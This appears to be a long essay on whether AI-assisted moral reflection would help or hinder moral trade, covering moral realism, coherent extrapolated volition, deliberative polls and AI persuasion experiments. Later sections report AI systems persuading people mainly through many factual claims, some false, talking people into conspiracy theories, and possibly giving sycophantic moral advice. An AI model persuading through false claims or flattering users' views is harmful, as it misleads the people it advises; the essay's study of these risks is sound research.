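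But the correct view would probably strike most people as strange or even alien. They could accept it without acting on it, or avoid learning it because they suspected it would make demands on them. Under realism, we should therefore expect people's beliefs to converge more than their behaviour. A deal can still work with people who accept the truth but barely act on it, and it takes less to secure. People who avoid learning the truth look more like a case of hardening.

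A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether moral realism should make us less worried about threats, suggesting that people would stop being so overconfident in mistaken moral views if they grew more intelligent. The reply was that threats could remain a problem, because many or most people might still not act on the right views. Both arguments rest on guesses about how belief and motivation would interact in minds much better than ours.

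### If there are none

If moral realism is false, convergence depends on what people would come to want. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism. In its simplest version, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it, so other people would converge accurately, by your standards, only if they came to share your present preferences. People can't all come to share each other's present preferences, if only because each person cares more about avoiding her own starvation than about strangers avoiding theirs.

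In the more sophisticated version that Carlsmith examined, people's idealised selves are what count, and these might agree even though the people themselves don't. They would agree if there were one correct way to idealise a person, but Forethought thinks that someone who is suspicious of objective moral truth has little reason to believe there is one. If people choose for themselves how to reflect, their conclusions depend on what Forethought calls "free parameters", choices that neither facts nor logic settle.

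Suppose two people with different views both reflect and become classical utilitarians, who think that pleasure and the absence of suffering are all that matter. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. If there are no moral facts, nothing about the experiences themselves determines how valuable they are, and shared human preferences wouldn't help much either. Forethought compares the task to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

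People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle. They must choose a theory of wellbeing, decide whether things like beauty matter in their own right, and weigh different goods against each other. If extra amounts of a good add less and less value, they must also agree on the exact rate of decline. Even with a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, two people would agree on all of them only 12 percent of the time.

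The effect on trade depends on how much worse each of the two utilitarians thinks the other's favourite experience is than her own. Say each controls a galaxy, and each thinks the other's favourite is 95 percent as good as her own. Without a deal, each gets 1.95 out of a possible 2, so their remaining disagreement hardly matters. If the figure is 5 percent, each gets 1.05, and a hybrid experience would have to be more than 52.5 percent as good as each one's favourite to be worth making. Two exacting utilitarians might not find such a hybrid. They would then have neither a shared goal nor a deal despite nearly agreeing, like Annie and Bob, who worshipped different deities.

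Forethought expects something like the second case because it thinks only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Much of its pessimism comes from this assumption, which no one can test now, rather than from the free parameters themselves.

### Choices about how to reflect

People can reflect in different ways. They may differ in how they resolve contradictions between their preferences, or whether they resolve them at all. Some may trust their intuitions while others prefer simple theories, and they may find different arguments persuasive. They may also set different limits on how far reflection can take them from their original views.

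Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives an example of how this could happen even with one person. She prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics have found circular preferences like this. A helper could offer her all three at once and see which she takes, give her the one she would enjoy most, or explain the contradiction and ask what she wants, though her answer might depend on how the helper explained it. These methods could produce different toppings from the same starting preferences.

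There is good evidence that people start out with contradictory moral views, but it is unknown how far apart they would end up on questions like the moral status of animals if they resolved those contradictions in different ways. According to Hassan, the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought ethics generally differs from science in that scientists who disagree about a theory usually agree about what kind of evidence would settle it, while people who disagree about ethics have no accepted method for settling anything.

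Forethought sets out three possibilities: almost no beings with different preferences converge, humans converge with one another but not with aliens and AIs, or a reasonably large share of all of them converge. It thinks the second is less plausible than people usually assume, because if the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too vague to guide all humans to it. Agreement would then have to come from something outside human nature, which would guide aliens and AIs too.

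This argument is about exact agreement. Human nature could still bring people most of the way there, which would be enough to change many ordinary moral trades. A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* makes a related objection, accepting that the best futures are a narrow target but pointing out that on Forethought's account we will probably miss it. The commenter suggests that it might therefore be better to think about how society can reliably improve from where it is. In the same thread, Moorhouse says that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be wildly better than today's world.

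### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should begin by acting on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so Fred really wants box B. The AI would make the same kind of inference for everyone, about much harder questions, and act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

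The proposal needs some agreement, but Yudkowsky didn't expect people to agree on everything. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand theory of morality for everyone to find. He worried that 80 percent of people might turn out to want one thing and 20 percent another, and that the majority might vote to exclude the minority. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

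He also didn't want the AI to decide by counting votes. A weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The AI would need more agreement to steer the future towards a specific outcome than to rule one out. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so it should leave that choice to them.

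If reflection works out this way, people would converge mostly on what to forbid, which would do little harm to moral trade. Some critics doubt that we can count on even this much agreement. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins by contrasting a hunter-gatherer who wants to become the new chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract mathematical question. Yudkowsky's response to such gaps was that the less a person's present self could understand an extrapolated wish, the less the AI should do to promote it, though it should still listen to warnings.

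People who don't expect to agree about ethics might still accept a shared method. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, but both could accept one that works out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, Alice and Bob might expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. But before anyone has worked out those wishes, Alice has no good argument to convince a third person, Carol, that the AI should follow Alice's wishes rather than Bob's. An AI that takes everyone's extrapolated wishes into account is the easiest for all three to accept.

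Like the bet between Ava and Ben on moral realism, this agreement is easiest to reach while nobody knows the result. It also has the same weakness, because Alice would want to get out if she learned that she was in the 20 percent.

Even a small minority can cause serious trouble, depending on the default. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning to Arbital's article, which he credited to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose people with different extrapolated values bargain, and if they fail to agree, a random person becomes dictator. Ninety-nine percent of people would create a future worth 1 to one another, and 1 percent would sincerely prefer a hell that the others score at −100. The average value of the default to the majority is then

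0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The 99 percent of people who have converged would be better off with nothing than with the default, so the other 1 percent could demand almost everything in return for not making a hell. The 99 percent would get a terrible deal despite having converged.

### Advisers who already agree

People may also choose AI advisers who share their views, as politicians do with human ones. In Forethought's examples, someone could ask for moral advice that takes for granted environmentalism, a particular religion, or the overriding importance of biological humans. Developers would also give advisers different training and personalities.

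If Paul had used such an adviser, chosen for its loyalty to contractualism, it might have helped him answer the objection that changed his mind. He would then have understood his own view better and been more confident in it, which is clarification with some hardening.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter took this further and imagined many factions, each using its own AI to develop its own views, with something like a United Nations for AIs to keep the peace. The authors replied that they also don't expect AI advice to bring everyone to the same moral views, even in the long run.

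Developers might find it hard to build an adviser that does better. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse explains that it is much easier to train an AI in a skill when there is plenty of uncontroversial data on what counts as a right answer. Moral reasoning has no such data, because people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An AI could end up imitating good moral reasoning while telling people what they want to hear. Another commenter worries about bad or sycophantic moral advice, and about people not thinking to ask for advice.

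Claude users rated potentially distorting conversations highly, which is weak evidence that people like such advice, but each rating covers a single conversation. Nobody has tracked which moral advisers people choose over years. Some people may want an adviser that argues with them, as Victoria might if she cared more about being right about animals than about feeling sure.

People could still make deals if they chose AI advisers that shared their moral views. An adviser that never questions Paul's contractualism can still tell him that Victoria would offer a lot in return for something he barely minds giving up. But an adviser would prevent a trade if the person it served saw any compromise as a betrayal, because it would then have no reason to look for deals.

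## What experiments on deliberation and AI advice show

No study has yet followed people as they reflect on their values for years with good AI advisers. Researchers have measured shorter-term changes by asking people the same questions before and after a weekend of discussion, a meeting with their neighbours or a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot. Some of these experiments brought people's views closer together, some clarified them, and some pushed them further apart. Nearly all of them recorded opinions about public policy, not what people would give up for each other, so the results bear indirectly on moral trade.

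### A weekend in Dallas

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend and then survey them again. Participants read briefing papers that people on opposing sides have checked for balance. They discuss the arguments in small groups with neutral moderators and question panels of experts who disagree. They never vote or try to reach a joint decision, and they fill in the final questionnaire in private.

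In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe a poll of this kind held over a weekend in Dallas in September 2019. There, 526 registered American voters rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and another 844 voters answered the same questions without attending. The two parties started far apart on 26 of the proposals, with at least 15 percent of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans at the other. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26.

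| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let fewer refugees settle in the US | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
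| Give every child a savings bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08, 7.94 | 3.49, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |
| Average of all 26 | | | 3.95, 3.04 |

The parties converged modestly, with more than three quarters of the average gap remaining after the weekend. The convergence was concentrated on the proposals where they had been furthest apart, and they moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21.

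Some possible trades would have disappeared. Before the weekend, the average Republican was mildly against protecting people who had come to the US as children, and the average Democrat was strongly in favour. A Republican could have offered to accept the policy in return for a concession on something else. Afterwards the average Republican supported it, and so had nothing to trade, like Paul after he came to care about animals. We can't tell how much anyone gained or lost, because a rating of 10 doesn't show how much a person would give up for the proposal.

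It's also unclear how far people's moral views changed. Democrats became less supportive of the savings bond partly because they worried about its cost given the large national debt, and of the minimum wage because a single national figure wouldn't reflect local differences. Someone can change her mind for these reasons without caring any less about poor children.

On all 26 proposals, the people with the most extreme opinions also moved closer together, by significantly more than people with equally extreme opinions who had stayed at home. This comparison is needed because those who started at 0 or 10 could only move inwards, so some of them would have done so just by answering the questions twice.

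Feelings changed more than opinions did. On a "feeling thermometer", Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 degrees, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the ratings of voters who stayed at home hardly moved. This could help moral trade even on questions where nobody changed their mind. In Pelc's survey, the most common specific reservation about a deal was that the other person might not keep it, and people may be more willing to trust someone they don't dislike, though the Dallas experiment didn't test this.

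The effects on opinion don't seem to have lasted. Fishkin and colleagues report that some faded, though a difference in how people intended to vote was still large more than a year later. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the experiment, says that people ultimately returned to their old views. Someone who signed a permanent deal at the end of the weekend might therefore have regretted it by the following summer.

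The effect of a weekend like this may also depend on talking with other participants. In earlier deliberative polls that separated reading from talking, people who only received the information hardly changed their opinions. An AI adviser supplies information in conversation, so it falls somewhere between a briefing paper and a small group.

### Disagreeing along the same line

People can leave a discussion as divided as they entered it and still find it easier to compromise. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this with nine deliberative polls in which participants had ranked three or more options. The polls covered 13 issues, including how to meet electricity demand in Texas, whether Australia should become a republic and what to do about the airport in New Haven, Connecticut.

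Political scientists call a set of rankings "single-peaked" if the options can be placed on one shared line so that each person's preferences fall steadily on either side of their favourite. Suppose the options are coal, which is cheap and dirty, wind, which is clean and expensive, and natural gas, which is in between. Someone who cares mainly about cost ranks them coal, gas, wind, and someone who cares mainly about clean air ranks them wind, gas, coal. These rankings are opposite, but both fit on a line from cheap to clean. A ranking of coal, wind, gas doesn't fit, because gas is in the middle of the line but ranked last.

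In real groups some people never fit, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line.

| Issues | Share that fits one line, before | Share that fits one line, after |
|---|---|---|
| Seven issues with little previous public debate | 49% | 63% |
| Three issues with a moderate amount | 31% | 42% |
| Three widely debated issues | 75% | 75% |

The share rose by about 10 percentage points on average across the 13 issues. But the chance that two randomly chosen participants would have the same first choice rose on only four issues, and fell by about 5 percentage points on average. This is the clearest case of clarification in these experiments, because people learned what they disagreed about without coming to agree on what to do.

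Learning seems to have mattered. Participants who knew the most about the issue by the end became 15 points more likely to fit one line, compared with 5 points for those who knew less. On the widely debated issues, the first group became 8 points more likely to fit one line, while the second became about 11 points less likely. An adviser that helped everyone learn might therefore do better than the polls did.

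The 75 percent in the last row of the table is less encouraging than it looks, because with only three options at least two thirds of people who have clear preferences will always fit some line. Questions about animals or abortion are probably more like the future of the monarchy, another widely debated issue, than the choice of power stations in Texas.

People who place their options along the same line can see where to look for a moral trade. Two people who want opposite ends both prefer the middle to the other's favourite. Annie and Bob disagreed about which deity to worship, so they had no middle to look for.

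But ranking gas second doesn't show that it is worth choosing as a compromise. If each person considers the other's favourite worthless, gas, like any hybrid good, has to be more than half as good as her own favourite to be worth choosing. The ranking shows only that she thinks gas is better than worthless.

A shared line has another advantage, which List and colleagues mention in passing. If everyone's ranking fits the line, a group can choose the favourite of the person in the middle, and nobody can get a result she likes better by misreporting her own ranking. Someone on the coal side gains nothing by exaggerating, because she is already on that side of the middle person. Paul had a reason to exaggerate how much he would miss meat, and this rule would remove it. But the rule suits a vote better than a trade, because people at either end may get a result they like less than no decision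 at all.

### Talking to people who already agree

The voters in Dallas sat in mixed groups, but Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, grouped 63 people in Colorado by city. Groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

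*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that opinions within each group also became more alike. This was true even of opinions people gave anonymously, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to fit in with their neighbours.

Sunstein gives two explanations for this kind of result. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments people hear favour the side they already lean towards. People also compare themselves with the others and shift their views to match. The deliberative poll works against both with balanced papers and private questionnaires, and Fishkin and colleagues think this is why their voters moved closer together. The Dallas voters also had a whole weekend to question experts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing people with different views.

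The Colorado researchers measured what people thought, not whether they would compromise, so their results are only indirect evidence of hardening. Pelc found that people with stronger views were somewhat less willing to trade. If discussion had strengthened the Coloradans' views in the same sense, fewer of them would have accepted a deal with the other city. But in the arrow model, people who move further apart have more to gain from a deal until the angle between their ideals reaches 120°.

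Within each city, the effect could be the opposite, because people who become more alike have more shared goods to fund together, as the nationalist did with a billion fellow nationalists. Boulder residents might become better at funding what they all want but worse trading partners for Colorado Springs.

An AI adviser that takes its user's outlook for granted would supply the same one-sided arguments as a like-minded group. It might not exert the same social pressure, unless it told the user what people like her tend to think. Nobody seems to know which of Sunstein's two causes matters more, so it is hard to say whether talking privately with such an adviser would have a weaker effect than the group discussions in Boulder.

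### Philosophers and the order of the questions

If reflection makes judgements more reliable, professional philosophers' judgements should be the most reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Each person judged two stories about a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In one, they could save the five by switching the boxcar to a sidetrack, where it would kill one person. In the other, they could save the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path or, in another version, by dropping someone through a trapdoor. People's answers varied with the order of the stories.

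Participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everybody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

The order and wording affected philosophers' answers at least as much as other academics' answers. This was true even of philosophers who said they were experts on these problems and of those who said they already had a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider the arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering, but this made no difference. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post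 on the philosophy site Daily Nous, says that later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

Fifteen seconds of thought is very different from months with a good adviser, so that part of the experiment is weak evidence. The results for experts are more worrying, because many of them had thought about the runaway boxcar for years. But they may never have considered the effect of the wording, and an adviser that showed a person both versions side by side might reduce that effect.

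In an earlier study, the same two researchers found what they called tentative evidence that the order of cases could also affect which general principles philosophers later endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, roughly the view that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. If this finding holds up, two people who start with the same views could adopt different principles because they considered the same cases in a different order, and one might then refuse a concession that the other would make.

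The same trade can also be offered in different words. Victoria could tell Paul that changing his diet would save dozens of chickens, or that dozens of chickens will die unless he changes it. If his answer depends on which she says, a change in the gains from trade may result only from a change in her phrasing.

### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which an AI system mediated between people who disagreed. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work on communication inspired it. It works in steps:

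1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as immigration, Brexit or universal childcare.
2. The system writes a statement that it predicts the whole group would endorse.
3. The members criticise the statement.
4. The system revises it in the light of their criticisms.

The researchers had trained the system on earlier groups' ratings to write statements that people approved of. Over 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Afterwards, participants often moved closer to a shared position. The mediation caused this shift, since groups that only read one another's opinions stayed as divided as before.

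Tessler and colleagues found that the statements prominently featured dissenting opinions and didn't simply appeal to the majority, which suggests that the convergence didn't come just from the majority getting its way.

It is harder to say whether this counts as reflection than it was for Paul's adviser. Nobody had decided in advance what a group should conclude about childcare, but the designers wanted it to find something to agree on and rewarded the system for getting approval. A system built this way would not help a group that would do better by keeping its differences and trading on them.

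It also looks for agreement on one question at a time. If it had mediated between Victoria and Paul on whether to eat meat, it would have searched for a statement about meat that both could endorse, and perhaps found a bland one about treating farm animals decently. Their actual deal depended on bringing in poverty, a separate issue, and it required Paul to change his diet, not just endorse a statement. A mediator for moral trade would need to ask each person what else they cared about and what they would give up.

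There isn't much other evidence to compare this with. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that people have speculated a lot about using language models in deliberation but have done relatively little empirical work on how well the models do it.

### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive AI

Many more experiments have studied AI systems that try to change people's minds. The largest comparison with skilled humans, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people in total. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI system or a human. The researchers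 subtracted the change in ratings among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

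Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for human persuaders.

This was persuasion by the test used for Paul's adviser, because the researchers had chosen the conclusion beforehand, though it may have felt a lot like reflection to the people taking part. The AI systems won mostly by making factual claims. An unrestricted system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers made it write at a human's length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted how far people moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

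Similarly, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews large experiments in which factual detail persuaded people far more than tailoring messages to them did, though one study found a clear benefit from tailoring. The worry about personalised advisers hijacking people's values may therefore be too narrow, because an adviser that knows nothing about Paul could persuade him with a long list of facts, some of them wrong.

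An observer could easily mistake the result of AI persuasion for convergence. Suppose a hundred people support a policy and a hundred oppose it. If an AI system argues for the policy, and 48 opponents change sides while no supporter does, the split becomes 148 to 52. If the system argues against it equally well, the split becomes 52 to 148. People would be closer to agreement in both cases, and the difference between the outcomes would come entirely from the system's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people into them.

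When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Teng and colleagues found no fading in Hong Kong, but they checked after only two weeks. So if Paul gives up meat after one long talk with a chatbot, Victoria would be unwise to cancel her payments right away.

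Each of these figures comes from a handful of paid conversations between strangers, but a person might talk to the same adviser every evening for years. Nobody has tested whether the effects of many conversations add up, and this matters far more for AI-assisted reflection than the effect of any one conversation. Less research covers moral advice specifically. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett, as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance.

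The fourth experiment involved real money. People talked to an AI system, to one of 18 professional fundraisers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, or about an unrelated topic. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more and those who talked to the fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the same people had another £1 to divide, and the researchers detected no effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

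Cheap persuasion could replace some moral trade. If a chatbot could talk Paul out of eating meat for a few cents, Victoria might use it instead of trading with him, and the poor would lose her gift. But as long as the effects of such persuasion keep fading, she would have to persuade him again every few months, and he might stop listening. A deal is better for her in this respect because it gives him his own reason to keep it.

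### Measuring the gains before and after reflection

None of these researchers asked people to trade one thing for another. The donors to Save the Children gave up money but got no concession in return. Pelc did offer people deals, but gave them no time with an adviser in between. Because the longest treatment lasted a weekend, a weak pull towards a common view would look much like random drift.

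One experiment could fill part of this gap. Researchers would pair people who support opposing causes, as Rebecca and Christopher do, and give each of them £20 for charity. Without a deal, each person's £20 would go to their own cause. The pair could instead agree to send the money to a third charity, such as a children's hospital, or divide it some other way.

Before any bargaining, the researchers would need to know how each person values the options. They could ask her to choose between, for example, £10 for the hospital and £4 for her own cause, and then raise the second amount until she switched. A computer would carry out one of her choices at random, so misreporting them would only risk getting her something she liked less. Her answers would show how much a pound for the hospital is worth to her in pounds for her own cause, which can be called h. Similar questions would give v, the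 worth of a pound for the other side, which is negative if she would pay to prevent it. Her gain if both people give everything to the hospital is then

40h − 20(1 + v)

The pair would bargain by text for real money, which would show how much of the possible gain they captured. After a few months of reflection, they would answer the same questions and bargain again. The figures are invented and describe one person.

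| In pounds for her own cause | Before reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| £1 for the hospital (h) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| £1 for the other side (v) | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Value with no deal | 10 | 16 |
| Value if both give to the hospital | 20 | 24 |
| Gain from the deal | 10 | 8 |

Her gain has fallen by £2, mostly because the other side's spending now bothers her less. By her old values the deal is still worth £20, since the same £40 goes to the same hospital. So the researchers should score each round's outcome by both her old answers and her new ones. They should also repeat the questions using money she keeps for herself as the unit, in case she comes to care more or less about her own cause.

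To tell reflection from everything else that could change her answers, the researchers would assign pairs at random to different groups.

| Between the two rounds | What the group helps to measure |
|---|---|
| People wait and do nothing special | Changes that come with time, or from answering twice |
| Each person talks every week to an AI adviser that gives facts, arguments and objections on all sides | The effect of reflection |
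| The same, with a different AI model that presents the material in reverse order | Accidents of order and wording |
| Each person talks every week to an AI system that argues for a cause the researchers picked at random | The effect of persuasion |
| People meet in mixed groups with moderators, as in Dallas | The effect of talking to opponents |

If the two groups with balanced advisers reached different views, the advice would have steered them. If they reached the same views and still held them a year later, it would be more reasonable to call the change reflection. People in the fourth group would have to agree beforehand that their adviser might be one-sided, and the researchers would have to tell them afterwards whether it was.

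The answers would also help distinguish the three outcomes. Convergence would show up as a rise in v. Clarification would leave v and h roughly unchanged, but people would contradict themselves less often and pairs would find better deals, perhaps by replacing the hospital with a more effective charity. Hardening would show up as people turning down deals that are good by their own stated rates, or refusing to name a rate.

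It would also be worth telling half of the pairs about the second round of bargaining before they start to reflect. Paul had a reason to put off talking to his adviser if he expected to be paid for staying as he was. If the people who knew about the bargaining used their advisers less, or reported smaller changes, this would be some evidence that people respond to that incentive.

The experiment would be large but feasible. If the gain varies across pairs with a standard deviation of £8, detecting a £2 difference between two groups would take about 250 pairs in each by the usual statistical standards. About two thirds of the people in the persuasion experiments on policy answered the follow-up survey months later. Both members of a pair have to come back, so only about 47 percent of pairs might finish. Five groups would then need about 5,300 people at the start, which is fewer than Hackenburg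 and colleagues recruited. If one round per pair paid out, the donations would total roughly £107,000.

A £20 gift involves much smaller stakes than a change of diet, let alone a division of galaxies. The researchers could ask the same people hypothetical questions about larger stakes, and compare their hypothetical choices with their real ones where both are possible. If people who say they would never trade do so readily when £20 is at stake, or people who say they would trade refuse, their answers about galaxies deserve less weight.
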